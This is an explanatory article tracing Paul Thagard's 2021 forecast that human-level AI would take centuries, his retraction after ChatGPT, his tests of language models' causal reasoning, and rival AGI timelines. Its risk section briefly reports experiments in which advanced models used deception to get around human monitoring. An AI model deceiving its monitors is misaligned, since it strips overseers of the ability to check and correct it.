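# Paul Thagard's forecasts of when AI will match or surpass human intelligence

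## What did Thagard forecast in 2021, and why did he expect it to take centuries?

Paul Thagard is a Canadian philosopher and cognitive scientist who has spent most of his career at the University of Waterloo. In October 2021 MIT Press published his book *Bots and Beasts*, which compares the intelligence of machines, animals and people. Thagard concluded in the book that artificial intelligence (AI) would probably need centuries to match human intelligence. He withdrew this forecast after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

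Thagard is a philosopher with long experience in computing. In his curriculum vitae, Thagard (2025) lists a doctorate in philosophy from Toronto, with a thesis on explanation and scientific inference, and a master's degree in computer science from the University of Michigan, which he earned in 1985 while already teaching philosophy. After six years of research in psychology and cognitive science at Princeton, he moved to Waterloo in 1992, where he was professor of philosophy until 2016 and ran the cognitive science program for almost two decades. Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychologists, philosophers, neuroscientists, linguists and computer scientists. One of its standard methods is to write a program that imitates some part of human thinking and check whether it behaves as people do. Thagard has been building models of this kind for more than 40 years.

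Four terms recur in the debate Thagard joined. Human-level AI equals people across the whole range of human mental abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is now the usual name for AI with general ability at about the human level, although definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every ability, not just a few. As Wilks (2019) pointed out in discussing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, computers have long outperformed people in narrow fields from arithmetic to chess, but nobody considers a calculator superintelligent. The singularity is a supposed point at which self-improving AI outruns human intelligence and control. The idea is that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better designer, and so on.

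### The checklist and the report cards

Thagard took the view that human intelligence is more than IQ. A single score would be of little use for comparing machines with animals, so he used people as the standard and made a checklist of twenty characteristics of their intelligence. He then judged how far each of the smartest machines and most intelligent animals had these characteristics, and recorded the results on a report card. According to the summary from Penguin Random House, the machines included Watson (the IBM program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011), AlphaZero (a game-playing program from Google's DeepMind), virtual assistants and self-driving cars. The animals included octopuses, dogs, dolphins, bees and chimpanzees.

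Nobody can observe a decision or a feeling inside an octopus, let alone a car, so the comparison needs a principled way of attributing mental capacities to nonhumans. Thagard (2021) explained in the preface to *Bots and Beasts* that he drew on philosophy for this, and on psychology and neuroscience for an account of the mechanisms that make intelligence possible.

The checklist accordingly mixes two sorts of characteristic. Features are things that an intelligent being can do, such as solving problems, making decisions, learning and creating. Mental mechanisms are the processes that, on Thagard's account, produce intelligence. Thagard (2026), in *AI Boom or Doom?*, a draft of his next book, names eight of them as benchmarks that he used in 2021:

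- **Images:** the mental pictures and sounds in which people sometimes think.
- **Concepts:** a concept such as *car* combines standard examples, typical features and explanations (that the thing is a car explains why it has a steering wheel).
- **Rules:** knowledge in if-then form, which need not be verbal. A farmer can follow the rule that pulling on a teat brings milk without ever putting it into words.
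- **Analogies:** the use of one case to understand another.
- **Emotions:** for Thagard a working part of thought, and not merely a disturbance of it.
- **Language:** the use of words and sentences to think and to communicate.
- **Intentional action:** doing something on purpose.
- **Consciousness:** having experiences.

Thagard's benchmarks were largely things he had tried to explain or program himself. He had written a book on analogy with the psychologist Keith Holyoak (*Mental Leaps*, 1995), another on emotion in thinking (*Hot Thought*, 2006), and papers that model concepts and emotions with simulated neurons. He had also used a self-driving car as a philosophical case, in a 2008 paper with Christopher Parisien on how Stanley, a robotic Volkswagen, represents the world. This experience is a good reason to take his sense of the benchmarks' difficulty seriously, but with some caution,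 because a person who has spent decades building such mechanisms by hand may find it hard to imagine another way of getting them.

Thagard gave every leading AI system low ratings on these mechanisms. Watson beat human champions at a quiz, which is evidence of problem solving and some facility with language, but it had no emotions, experiences, or purposes of its own. AlphaZero earned some credit for learning because it taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, but it could not have discussed its games. Thagard also counted the ability to learn how to learn among people's advantages over the machines and animals of the time.

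The animals' results differ in kind from the machines'. Thagard thinks consciousness began when animals such as fish developed brains large enough to combine thoughts. On this view, a fish has something Watson lacked, even though it cannot answer quiz questions. A report card's main advantage over a single score is that it can show these different strengths and weaknesses. Its main difficulty is combining twenty entries into one verdict. If human-level AI means matching humans across the whole range, a machine has to do well on every entry, so the date depends on the ability that takes longest to achieve.

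### The forecast

In the draft of his new book, Thagard restates his 2021 conclusion that filling in the gaps in AI performance would likely take "centuries rather than decades". *Notes for Chapter 1* (Thagard, 2025), the notes to the new book, cites the forecast to page 90 of the 2021 book, the last page of its chapter on machines.

Thagard hedged his forecast with "likely" and gave neither a year nor a probability. Still, "rather than decades", read literally, means that human-level AI would arrive after about 2120 at the earliest. It also implies that he rejected a near singularity.

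Unlike some philosophers, who deny that any machine could ever think, Thagard did not consider human-level AI impossible, but he did not expect it soon. In the preface, he presented the weaknesses of existing systems as a blueprint for research that would bring machines closer to human intelligence, and he recommended policies to make sure this work served human needs.

### From missing mechanisms to centuries

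Set out as premises, the reasoning looks like this:

1. People are intelligent because of a set of mental mechanisms.
2. The AI systems of 2021 lacked most of these mechanisms, or had only weak versions of them.
3. Each missing mechanism is hard to build.
4. Therefore machines will probably not match human intelligence for centuries.

Thagard explicitly stated that the mechanisms support intelligence and that the machines rated poorly on them. The claim about difficulty is a reconstruction, but the argument needs it to reach any conclusion about time, and the history of AI strongly supported it. Researchers had tried formal logic, if-then rules, concept-like structures such as frames and scripts, and reasoning about causes with probabilities. In the draft, Thagard says that all of these approaches had some success but none came near human-level intelligence. Optimists had also been wrong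 before. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 39 years after that prediction.

The argument also depends on the premise that machines must reach intelligence in roughly the way humans do. If they can reach it another way, a list of the human mechanisms they lack doesn't show how far they have to go.

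Deep Blue won at chess without playing as people do. It searched enormous numbers of positions by brute force, with much careful tuning by expert players. So at least one ability that people had regarded as a mark of intelligence did not require human mechanisms. A defender of Thagard would reply that this approach worked only because chess is a small, closed world with fixed rules, and that the same program could do nothing else. This was a strong reply in 2021, when the most impressive machines were still mostly specialized and it was reasonable to suspect that generality comes from the human mechanisms.

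Thagard had a separate reason for thinking that what a mind is made of matters. In a 2022 article in *Philosophy of Science*, he argued that the energy requirements of real systems undermine substrate independence, the doctrine that the same mind could run on any suitable material, whether brain tissue or silicon. One can accept that argument and still doubt the premise about the human route, because even if silicon could not support the same mind as a brain, it might support a different mind with equal abilities.

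Part of the difficulty is Thagard's checklist of twenty characteristics, which covers both what a being can do and how it does it. A machine might equal people at every task but feel nothing, and whether it counted as human-level AI would depend on which of these matters more. It would not count if emotion and consciousness are part of intelligence, but it would if they are only the means by which evolution happened to produce intelligent behavior. Nobody had to settle this in 2021, because machines fell short in both ability and method.

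Even if AI has to take the human route, that is weak support for a forecast of centuries. The number of missing mechanisms indicates how much work remains, but not how fast it will go. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eight mechanisms takes 25 years to build. If researchers have to build them one after another, the job takes 200 years, and Thagard is right. If eight groups work side by side, it takes 25. And if a single method delivers several mechanisms at once, the number of gaps hardly matters. Choosing between these cases requires evidence about the pace and direction of research, which a report card on AI at a single moment doesn't provide.

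The reviewers quoted by the publisher were more interested in the book's account of intelligence than in its timetable. In an extract on Penguin Random House's *Bots and Beasts* page, the reviewer for the journal *Essays in Philosophy* calls the book "continually thought provoking" and agrees that intelligence probably has many facets and dimensions. The reviewer for *Teaching Philosophy* praises its clear, succinct explanations and recommends it to teachers of the philosophy of mind and of technology. Publishers choose extracts that praise a book, so these are poor evidence of critics' objections. They do suggest that the checklist appealed to philosophers as a way of thinking about intelligence, whatever they thought of the date.

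### Other dates on offer

The science writer Michael Shermer had said much the same as Thagard about a timescale of centuries, but for a different reason. Shermer (2012) distrusted anyone who predicts that the biggest event in history will happen in their own lifetime, and remarked that he would like for once to hear a prediction for the year 2525. This is a fair warning against wishful thinking, but it has no bearing on what machines can do. Thagard's argument is better because it rests on an inspection of actual systems.

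Shermer's target was Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, who in 2005 had predicted the singularity for 2045, 24 years after *Bots and Beasts* appeared. The two forecasts are even further apart than their dates, because machines would have to match human intelligence some time before the singularity, when they would surpass it.

Chris Eliasmith, a philosopher and neuroscientist at Thagard's own university, Waterloo, expected human-level AI much sooner than Thagard did. The two had written several papers together, including one on whether the brain is a quantum computer and one on concepts. In *On the Eve of Artificial Minds* (2015), Eliasmith predicted artificial minds on a par with the average person in about fifty years, or roughly 2065. He gave three reasons. Models of the brain were growing quickly, and some already had tens of millions of simulated neurons. Engineers were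 designing "neuromorphic" chips, which work somewhat as neurons do and use far less power than ordinary processors. Funding was also higher than ever, and included a billion euros from the European Union for the Human Brain Project.

The human brain has about 100 billion neurons. The simulations were several thousand times smaller, but Eliasmith assumed that they would keep growing by orders of magnitude. He acknowledged that ordinary computers might need too much power at that scale and that the algorithms might not work in larger systems. He also doubted that there would be a sudden singularity, since machines already surpass people at some things and not at others, and he expected the shift to be gradual.

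Eliasmith and Thagard were colleagues who shared a general picture of the mind, but their dates were at least half a century apart. Eliasmith looked at trends in the tools, while Thagard looked at what existing machines could not yet do. They still agreed that progress would come through brain-like methods, which Eliasmith thought would let AI succeed where it had failed before. He knew of the rival view that standard backpropagation (the usual way of training an artificial neural network, by adjusting its connections to reduce its errors) might be enough if the network and the computer were big enough, but he wrote that he was not convinced.

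## What made him give up the forecast after ChatGPT?

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was the most public test of the idea Eliasmith doubted, that ordinary backpropagation might be enough in a big enough network. Thagard recalls in the 2026 draft that he was astonished because the program answered difficult questions in good prose and often with insight, although some answers were wrong. GPT-4 followed a few months later and did much better. His evaluation of AI was then little more than a year old, and he now calls it obsolete. He writes of his forecast of centuries, "I have never been so wrong so fast."

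He adds that the first ChatGPT was the first program he had seen convincingly pass the Turing test, in which people have to guess whether they are dealing with a person or a computer. He also lists eleven feats that no single human being could perform together. They include:

- passing the American medical and bar exams
- writing working code in dozens of programming languages
- translating between English and a hundred other languages
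- answering questions in any scientific field
- composing a poem in any standard style
- constructing philosophical arguments.

Many people can do one or two of these things, but the list is impressive for its breadth, which AlphaZero and the other specialized machines of 2021 lacked.

However, none of the eleven feats is a mental mechanism like those on which Thagard had rated the machines poorly. He also doesn't think that generative AI (his preferred name for ChatGPT and similar models, which produce new text, images or sound) works as people do. In a heading in the draft's table of contents, he calls it a poor model of human minds and brains. In effect, he has dropped the premise that machines must work roughly as people do to become intelligent, although he doesn't describe his change of mind that way.

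### Dating the change

The retraction comes from a draft of Thagard's *Boom or Doom?* dated 7 January 2026. MIT Press is due to publish the book in February 2027, so the wording could still change. There is little on record from the three years between ChatGPT's release and the draft. In 2023 Thagard asked one of the new models for a poem about artificial intelligence, and he found its couplet on whether people are the shepherds or the sheep chilling. He was evidently using the models by then, and they impressed him.

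Thagard had changed his mind about AI's abilities by 29 April 2024, when he posted *Can ChatGPT Make Explanatory Inferences?* online. The paper, which he revised that September, is the earliest firmly dated evidence of his new view. In its abstract, he credits ChatGPT with creative inferences in many domains and rejects the claim that such models are incapable of explanation, understanding or causal reasoning. He does not mention in the abstract how long human-level AI would take.

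Other sources add little, and nothing in this record shows exactly when Thagard gave up on centuries. His curriculum vitae, updated in August 2025, lists no other article with ChatGPT in its title. It also shows that *Bots and Beasts* came out in paperback in 2024, which put the old forecast back on sale when he already had good reason to doubt it. The *Videos, Podcasts, Press* page on his website lists talks on the creativity of generative AI and on AI risk, but gives no dates. Chartable's *Paul Thagard on AI, Free Energy Principle, and the Cognitive Science of Misinformation* describes an interview, from about the time of his 2024 book on misinformation, that covered ChatGPT. The draft reuses material from his *Psychology Today* blog, but he doesn't identify the passages. The first dated paper came about seventeen months after ChatGPT's release. The phrase "so fast" suggests that he changed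 his mind early, but he wrote it three years after the release.

### Why he thinks generative AI succeeded

ChatGPT is a transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Thagard explains how it works with the question "Do cats chase chipmunks?" The program turns each word into a vector, an ordered list of perhaps 300 numbers. It then adjusts the numbers to mark each word's position, because "cats chase chipmunks" and "chipmunks chase cats" use the same words in a different order. In the next step, called attention, it scores how much each word should contribute to understanding another. Human attention narrows awareness to a few items, but a transformer's attention can take in hundreds or thousands. The network learns to make predictions through backpropagation, which sets its parameters. These roughly correspond to the strengths of the connections between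 neurons in a brain.

Thagard gives several reasons why this worked when earlier approaches had not. Vectors can represent different kinds of information. A picture of ten by ten dots, for example, becomes a list of a hundred numbers, which the network can process in much the same way as a sentence. Attention lets the program handle context and relevance, which had been major problems for earlier language programs. The method also scales up much better than networks of probabilities, one of the older approaches. Much of the calculation can run in parallel on specialized chips, and Thagard puts the number of parameters in the billions for GPT-3 and above a trillion for GPT-4.

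Another reason was the breadth of the training data. Traditional AI programs kept to one domain, but a model trained on billions of web pages can discuss almost any topic. Thagard stresses that the model does more than store text, because training captures subtle statistical relationships that allow flexible answers. Further training with human feedback makes dangerous or hateful answers less likely.

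The models of 2024 and 2025 added chain-of-thought reasoning, working through a problem in steps before answering. A system can also produce several chains and take a majority vote on the result. This makes answers slower and more expensive, but it improved performance in mathematics and other fields where earlier models had done poorly.

If this account is right, the forecast of centuries failed because a single method supplied several of the missing mechanisms at once, or at least the performance they were supposed to make possible. Nobody had to write separate programs for concepts, rules and language. But Thagard is explaining the success in hindsight, and he doesn't try to measure how much each factor contributed. We can't tell from his list whether more of the same factors will supply whatever is still missing.

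Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of generative AI, said in a conversation at the World Science Festival that it had always been obvious that a richer database would make the models better able to "build an approximation of how people use words". He found it just as obvious that this would not be enough for AGI. In 2025, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that AI still lacks common sense. Thagard reports that Marcus's example is what every toddler learns about containers.

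Thagard replies that Marcus finds real problems but generalizes too far from them, because models have improved substantially within a few years. His own experience supports this. When his son Adam asked the first ChatGPT who Paul Thagard was, it replied that Thagard played guitar in a band called Rattlesnake Choir. ChatGPT 4 summarized his philosophy well but invented a pet dog that had supposedly influenced it. By the end of 2024, the o1 model summarized his views very well and said there was no published record of a pet. These are anecdotes, but they compare successive models on much the same subject, so they give some evidence about the pace of progress, which the 2021 report card could not.

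He also asked Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, how many elephants would fit in an Olympic pool. The answer seemed to him mathematically and physically sound, and it included a joke about Marcus. But one good answer does little to rebut Marcus's complaint that the models are unreliable. Marcus wants "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and Thagard objects that Marcus does not know how to build them. Their views on this point are closer than their exchange suggests, because Thagard goes on to praise a technique by Varun Dhanraj and Eliasmith that improves a network's reasoning with rules by giving its internal states symbolic structure.

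### Testing explanatory inference

Thagard's more careful evidence concerns explanatory inference, which he defines as creating and evaluating hypotheses that provide explanations. A mechanic who hears a grinding noise does both by thinking of worn brake pads and a trapped stone as possible causes, then deciding that the pads better explain when the noise occurs. Explanatory inference is also called abduction. According to *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), the philosopher Charles Peirce coined that term for inference from an effect to a hypothetical cause, and Gilbert Harman later popularized the idea of choosing the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence.

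Thagard was unusually well placed to judge this ability, since he had studied the subject for almost half a century when he tested ChatGPT. He published an article on the criteria for the best explanation in 1978. *Explanatory coherence* (1989) set out his own computational theory, in which seven principles determine how well a hypothesis fits with other propositions, including the evidence it explains.

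#### The apple

In March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky, with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, argued in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT can describe and predict but cannot explain. In their example, "the apple falls" is a description, and "the apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. To explain the fall, one has to add that gravity caused it and that the apple would not have fallen otherwise. They wrote that machine learning "does not posit any causal mechanisms or physical laws".

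Thagard tried Chomsky's example on ChatGPT 4, asking what happens when someone holding an apple opens the hand. It answered in about a hundred words that the apple falls because of gravity, in accordance with Newton's laws. It also answered that the apple would not have fallen if the hand had stayed closed, because the force from the hand would balance gravity, and that without gravity the apple would not fall from an open hand, because nothing would pull it down. ChatGPT 3.5 gave similar but shorter answers, and Google's Gemini and Grok 3 also did well. Thagard's son Adam, an engineer, gave answers comparable to ChatGPT's. Thagard concluded that the models' performance on Chomsky's own example refutes Chomsky's claim.

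Thagard's test does refute the strongest form of the claim, that programs like ChatGPT cannot give a causal explanation or say what would have happened otherwise. One clear success is enough to refute it, so it matters little here that the test was informal and that Thagard marked the answers himself.

Chomsky could still object that the model may only be repeating what people have written, since a falling apple is the standard illustration of gravity and the explanation appears countless times in the web text used to train it. Thagard also recommends asking what would have happened if the United States had not dropped atomic bombs on Japan. That question is less like a textbook exercise, but nobody can check the answer.

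An experiment on less familiar material suggests that the worry is justified for the early models. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, by Dettki, Lake and colleagues, compared people with four language models on problems where two causes can produce the same effect, such as rain and a sprinkler both wetting a lawn. The people and models rated how likely one cause or effect was, given information about the others. GPT-3.5 often made nonsensical inferences, even though it had handled the apple example correctly. A good answer to a familiar question is therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning in general.

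Thagard thinks ChatGPT has some understanding of what it writes. For him, understanding something means connecting it coherently with what one already knows, applying it in new situations, generalizing about it and communicating it to others, and he thinks ChatGPT can do these things to some degree. He quotes the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who argues that a system cannot become really good at predicting the next word unless it understands what people are saying. Thagard agrees that the models lack emotions and consciousness, but he does not think understanding requires either.

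#### The gooble

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, had a different objection. She, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy argued in 2023 that the models are excellent imitators but cannot innovate as small children do. Part of the evidence was a task that Gopnik and David Sobel had published in 2000. Children see objects of various shapes and colors, some of which set off a machine. The experimenter calls an object that sets it off a "blicket", and the children have to work out which other objects are blickets. They succeed in judging objects by their effect on the machine rather than their appearance. Google's LaMDA model failed a similar test.

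Thagard gave ChatGPT a version of the task with the word "gooble" in place of "blicket", so that it couldn't look up the answer in published papers. ChatGPT immediately inferred that what mattered was setting off the machine, and it picked the right object. When he asked how it had reached the answer, its reply described forming hypotheses about what might set off the machine. The reply added that it had not used Bayesian probabilities (a mathematical way of updating beliefs on new evidence) because it lacked the relevant numbers. Thagard suspects that the same is true of children. He concluded that ChatGPT was not merely imitating, and he blamed the earlier failure on LaMDA, which Google has since replaced with Gemini, a model that also passed the test.

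Changing the made-up word did little to disguise the problem. It still had a machine, some objects and a choice between looks and effects, and psychologists had been writing about problems like it for more than twenty years. A model could recognize the pattern and give the usual answer. A harder test would change the causal structure, for instance by using a machine that responds only to two objects together. The model's account of its own reasoning doesn't help much either, because it may be a plausible story made up afterwards. Thagard himself lists misleading explanations among the limitations of the newer reasoning models.

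Thagard is still right that a failure by LaMDA could not establish a permanent limit. Gopnik and her colleagues seem to have recognized this, since the title of their article refers to what such models cannot do "(yet)". The part of their case that still holds is that children learn by handling things, pushing them about and seeing what happens. Thagard accepts that a lack of interaction with the world is the main limitation of ChatGPT's understanding, and he expects connecting the models to robots to reduce it.

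#### Choosing the best theory

The third test is the broadest and the closest to Thagard's own work. He gave ChatGPT competing theories in more than twenty domains and asked it to choose the best. On global warming, for example, it answered that human energy use explains the evidence better than random fluctuation does. Thagard considers it excellent at this. He was astonished that it could also compare three ways of evaluating theories, which were Bayesian inference, his own theory of coherence and ChatGPT's own method. It said it used neither of the first two.

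Examples from twenty domains are much better evidence than a single example about an apple, and they make it hard to maintain that the models cannot evaluate explanations at all. But the global warming example has a well-known answer, so a model or a person can get it right by reporting what most scientists think, without weighing the theories. Where the answer is not settled, marking becomes difficult. *GEAR* (2025), a framework for testing abductive reasoning, points out that such tests often count one explanation as correct based on the test writer's judgment, although the evidence may support several. Its own tests also give a model credit for producing a range of plausible hypotheses. Later projects such as *AbductionBench* (2026) test the ability more systematically than one philosopher can in conversation.

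Inventing hypotheses may also be easier for the models than choosing between them. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* accepts that they seem to manage at least "weak" abduction, which means producing a plausible explanation without much commitment to it, but treats their reasoning as largely an appearance. Thagard rates their reasoning more highly, but he admits that he can't trace how ChatGPT's parameters produce its verdicts, whereas he can inspect the inputs and processing in his own coherence models. He calls it a "huge question" whether ChatGPT's evaluations can justify a conclusion. For now, he suggests, people can at least judge the reasons it writes out.

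## What does he expect now, and how soon?

Thagard has not replaced "centuries" with a new estimate. In the two chapters he has posted from the 2026 draft, he gives no year or probability for AGI or superintelligence. He does make statements about the future of AI, some much more definite than others.

### Common sense within a few years

Thagard comes closest to giving a date at the end of his reply to Gary Marcus. He writes that he "will not be surprised" if AI models equal people in common-sense reasoning about the world "within a few years", while surpassing almost everyone in scientific reasoning. A few years from January 2026 would be about 2029 or 2030.

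This remark is weaker than a prediction. Someone who hears that there is a 40% chance of rain won't be surprised if it rains, but hasn't predicted it. Still, the remark shows how far Thagard has moved, because a person who expected human-level AI to take centuries would have been very surprised to see common sense arrive by 2030.

The part about science adds little to the forecast, because he already rates ChatGPT above people without an advanced university degree at scientific reasoning, and they are the great majority of humanity. By his own account, AI had nearly surpassed "almost all of us" in science when he wrote the sentence. Common sense is the better test of the forecast, because he concedes that current models have trouble with it.

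Thagard is optimistic mostly because of the recent pace of improvement. He says that the models' ability to do human-like tasks increased exponentially from 2019 to 2025, citing an article in *IEEE Spectrum*. He also points to work on physical and spatial reasoning by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others, and to the use of generative AI in robots. He does not extend the exponential trend to get a date, as forecasters often do. He may have become wary of dates after 2021, and he clearly has little respect for the ones company heads give, remarking that Elon Musk announces every year that self-driving Teslas are a year away.

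Thagard writes "I predict" only once in these chapters, about four models that already existed. He expects ChatGPT 4, Gemini, Claude 3 and Llama 3 to handle the rest of the causal reasoning tasks that Alison Gopnik's group has given to children. This is easier to check than any of his claims about the future, since anyone with the models and the published tasks could test it.

### Robots soon, but not yet skillful ones

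Thagard is more confident about robots. He calls the joining of generative AI with robotics "imminent" and expects that ChatGPT and similar models will soon be able to see, hear and touch through robots.

Much of his case relies on robots to improve the models' grasp of causes and to connect their words more directly with things. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer is like a person in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by looking up symbols in a table, without understanding any of them. Thagard replies that even without robots, the models learn from texts by people who have observed the world, much as he learned about the Taj Mahal by reading, and that they can already take in pictures. But he thinks models that also learn through robots will put "the last nail in the coffin" of Searle's argument.

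It is less clear what "imminent" means. Thagard recognizes that connecting a language model to a robot is much easier than building a robot that is as good with its hands as a person. He says even a well-connected ChatGPT may lack the dexterity to milk a cow or push a plumber's snake down a drain. Until machines come closer to people's control of their limbs, they will be short of what philosophers call knowledge-how, which is knowing how to do something. He gives no date for that. He also thinks a robot could learn the physical difference between pushing and pulling without feeling any effort.

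He is even vaguer about reliability. Thagard considers an error rate of 3% pretty good and one of 20% too high for a model to count as knowing things. He hopes that ChatGPT will improve the way Wikipedia did. Wikipedia had many errors when it started in 2001 but was about as accurate as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by 2005. The comparison is loose, because nobody can fix an error in a network with a trillion parameters by editing a sentence, as anyone can do in a minute on Wikipedia.

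### The best scientists, and the missing chapter

At the end of the second chapter, Thagard asks how long it will be before the world's best scientists are computer models. This is a much higher standard than surpassing almost everyone, because a machine could reason better than 99% of people and still be worse than every leading physicist. He notes that an AI model can already do research on AI by generating hypotheses and testing them in computational experiments. The words "how long" suggest that he thinks this will happen eventually. But he has not committed himself, since he also lists "Will AI models become more intelligent than humans?" among the questions that the book will try to answer.

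Thagard says that the answer depends on the nature of intelligence, and he leaves the question to chapter 3, "Intelligence and Generality". The chapter's last three sections cover AGI, superintelligence and the future of intelligence, so if he gives a date, it is most likely there. None of the chapter's text seems to be public. Thagard has posted its first three notes, but they are about the number of ChatGPT users and the Turing test.

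MIT Press is due to publish Thagard's book *Boom or Doom?* on 16 February 2027, according to the publisher's listing. Its ten chapters cover knowledge, intelligence, consciousness, robots, ethics, art, regulation, scientific thinking and psychology. Penguin Random House says the book will appraise general intelligence and superintelligence using a theory of the features and mechanisms of intelligence. It could therefore include a new report card without forecasting a date.

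The posted chapters are also unfinished, with "XXX" in the acknowledgments where the copyeditor's and indexer's names should go. If Thagard leaves "within a few years" unchanged, readers in 2027 may count from the wrong year.

Thagard's more recent public work doesn't make clear what he expects now or how soon. He announced the book on his home page in February 2026 without giving a forecast. UQAM's *Coherence versus probability in models of reasoning and decision making* (2026), the abstract of a talk in Montreal that June, cites three of his works and raises the question of what the success of powerful new AI models reveals about rational thinking, but it gives no timetable. A list of talks that Thagard updated in August 2026 includes "Will Machines Ever Be Conscious?" and "Coherence, Emotion, and AI Risk". He may have given a date in one of these.

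### What is in the remote future?

Parts of the draft read as if human-level AI had almost arrived. Thagard writes of "machines approaching human intelligence" and of the "near-human functioning" of generative AI. Yet he also says that AI models might claim the same rights as people, perhaps including the vote, in "the remote future". If machines are already close to human intelligence, why would such claims be remote?

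How soon he expects human-level AI depends on which possibilities he is calling remote. The passage begins with AI models that "achieve or surpass human-level intelligence". He then imagines a model with consciousness, emotions and moral reasoning that demands rights, and concludes that "these possibilities" are far off. If he means everything in the passage, he considers human-level AI itself remote, and his view has changed much less than his retraction suggests.

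Thagard more likely means that only the conscious machine and its demands are remote. A few pages earlier, he describes machines capable of advanced moral reasoning as already arriving, so moral reasoning can't be why he places the rights-claiming model in the remote future. The remaining explanations are consciousness and emotion, which he agrees current models lack. He doesn't take a position on whether machines could ever be conscious, but he doesn't think they need to be conscious to know things. People skate and speak grammatically without being aware of the rules they follow, and he sees no reason why a machine couldn't have this kind of knowledge too.

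His checklist complicates this reading because it included emotion and consciousness. If he still requires them, full human-level AI would be as remote as machine consciousness, but if he now goes by performance alone, it could be only a few years away. He seems to have kept both standards, since the contents list shows one section of chapter 3 on the features of machine intelligence and another on its mechanisms. He could then find that AI performs much like people but works very differently, in which case a single date for human-level AI would make little sense.

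### How the timing affects his view of risk

In the preface, Thagard describes machines enslaving humanity as an extreme worry and human extinction as an even more extreme one, and calls both "far-fetched". Even so, his own experiments and other people's tests have convinced him that AI is becoming capable of great harm, and he writes that he would be greatly relieved if its accomplishments turned out to be hype.

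The harms that worry him most are close at hand. Thagard groups them by three human needs:

- **Competence:** companies have replaced hundreds of customer service agents with chatbots, and software engineers worry that their skills will become obsolete.
- **Relatedness:** lonely people turn to AI girlfriends and similar programs, which take them further from real human contact.
- **Autonomy:** governments and businesses could use AI for disinformation, autonomous weapons and decisions that serve evil leaders.

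He expects AI's good and bad effects to increase dramatically over "future years and decades". The worst outcomes he considers plausible are environmental damage from the models' energy use and a nuclear war that starts when AI systems in rival countries miscalculate.

These dangers don't require AGI. A system less intelligent than a person could help start a war by mistaking a flock of geese for a missile. Thagard's case for urgent regulation would still hold even if machines took another fifty years to acquire common sense.

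His dismissal of enslavement and extinction depends much more on timing. Thagard reports experiments in which advanced models could use deception to get around human monitoring, and he lists losing control of AI among the risks. He also accuses Musk and other "tech oligarchs" of being ready to hand the world over to superintelligent entities that cannot care about people. If ability arrives long before emotion, as the draft suggests, the first machines to surpass people will be unable to care about them. If those machines come soon, calling enslavement and extinction "far-fetched" looks too confident, so a reader needs his date for superintelligence to judge the claim. The publisher says the book will evaluate the most plausible ways in which AI could lead to human subordination or extinction, so he evidently thinks the possibility is worth examining.

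Thagard calls himself neither a "doomer" nor a "boomer". He defines a boomer as someone who thinks that AI will do far more good than harm, and a doomer as someone who thinks that it is certain to destroy humanity. Many people who fear extinction are not doomers by this definition, because they think it is possible rather than inevitable. Thagard says that the outcome is "still under human control", through the choices of people and their governments, though "still" implies that this might not last. As an example of an attempt to use that control, he cites an open letter from March 2023. More than 33,000 people, including many AI experts, signed it to demand a pause of at least six months in training powerful systems, but the companies carried on at full speed.

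### Other forecasters in late 2026

Some people building AI are far more definite than Thagard. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which is more than the common-sense reasoning that Thagard thinks might arrive on a similar timescale. The company's public position in September 2026 was also that AGI is close (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

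Shane Legg, another co-founder, has given "Minimal AGI" a 65% probability of arriving before 2028, which Digg reported as a provisional estimate (*Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). Thagard's "will not be surprised" is compatible with a probability of 65% or 30%, so his remark is much harder to score than Legg's.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the speed of AI's effects will be determined by how fast people and organizations change. Thagard also emphasizes human choices, but to explain whether AI turns out well or badly, not how fast its effects arrive. If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, machines could equal people in common sense by 2030 and still take much longer to change most workplaces.

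## How have his forecasts held up by December 2026?

Thagard's forecast has only partly failed by the standard he set in 2021. In his checklist, he graded machines on how they think as well as on what they can do, so a fair test has to assess each mental mechanism separately. The table below covers the eight mechanisms he names in the 2026 draft.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of one of its 2026 models, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI also reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out how unfamiliar games operate. According to Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

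| Mechanism | What current systems do | What Thagard says now |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Take in pictures and produce new ones | Grants it: the pictures represent things in the world |
| Concepts | Define, illustrate and apply concepts in almost any field | Grants it: ChatGPT readily gave five examples, five typical features and five uses of the concept of explanation |
| Rules | Work out the rules of unfamiliar games | Grants it in part: the models describe procedures well but lack physical skill |
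| Analogies | Apply methods from one field of mathematics to another | Gives no rating in the posted chapters |
| Emotions | Write fluently about feelings, which is no evidence of having any | Denies it |
| Language | Converse and write in dozens of languages | Grants it: ChatGPT writes better poems and stories than most people |
| Intentional action | Fill in forms, update records and finish long computer tasks | Expects robots to extend it |
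| Consciousness | Nothing that experts agree is a sign of it | Denies it for current models and leaves the future open |

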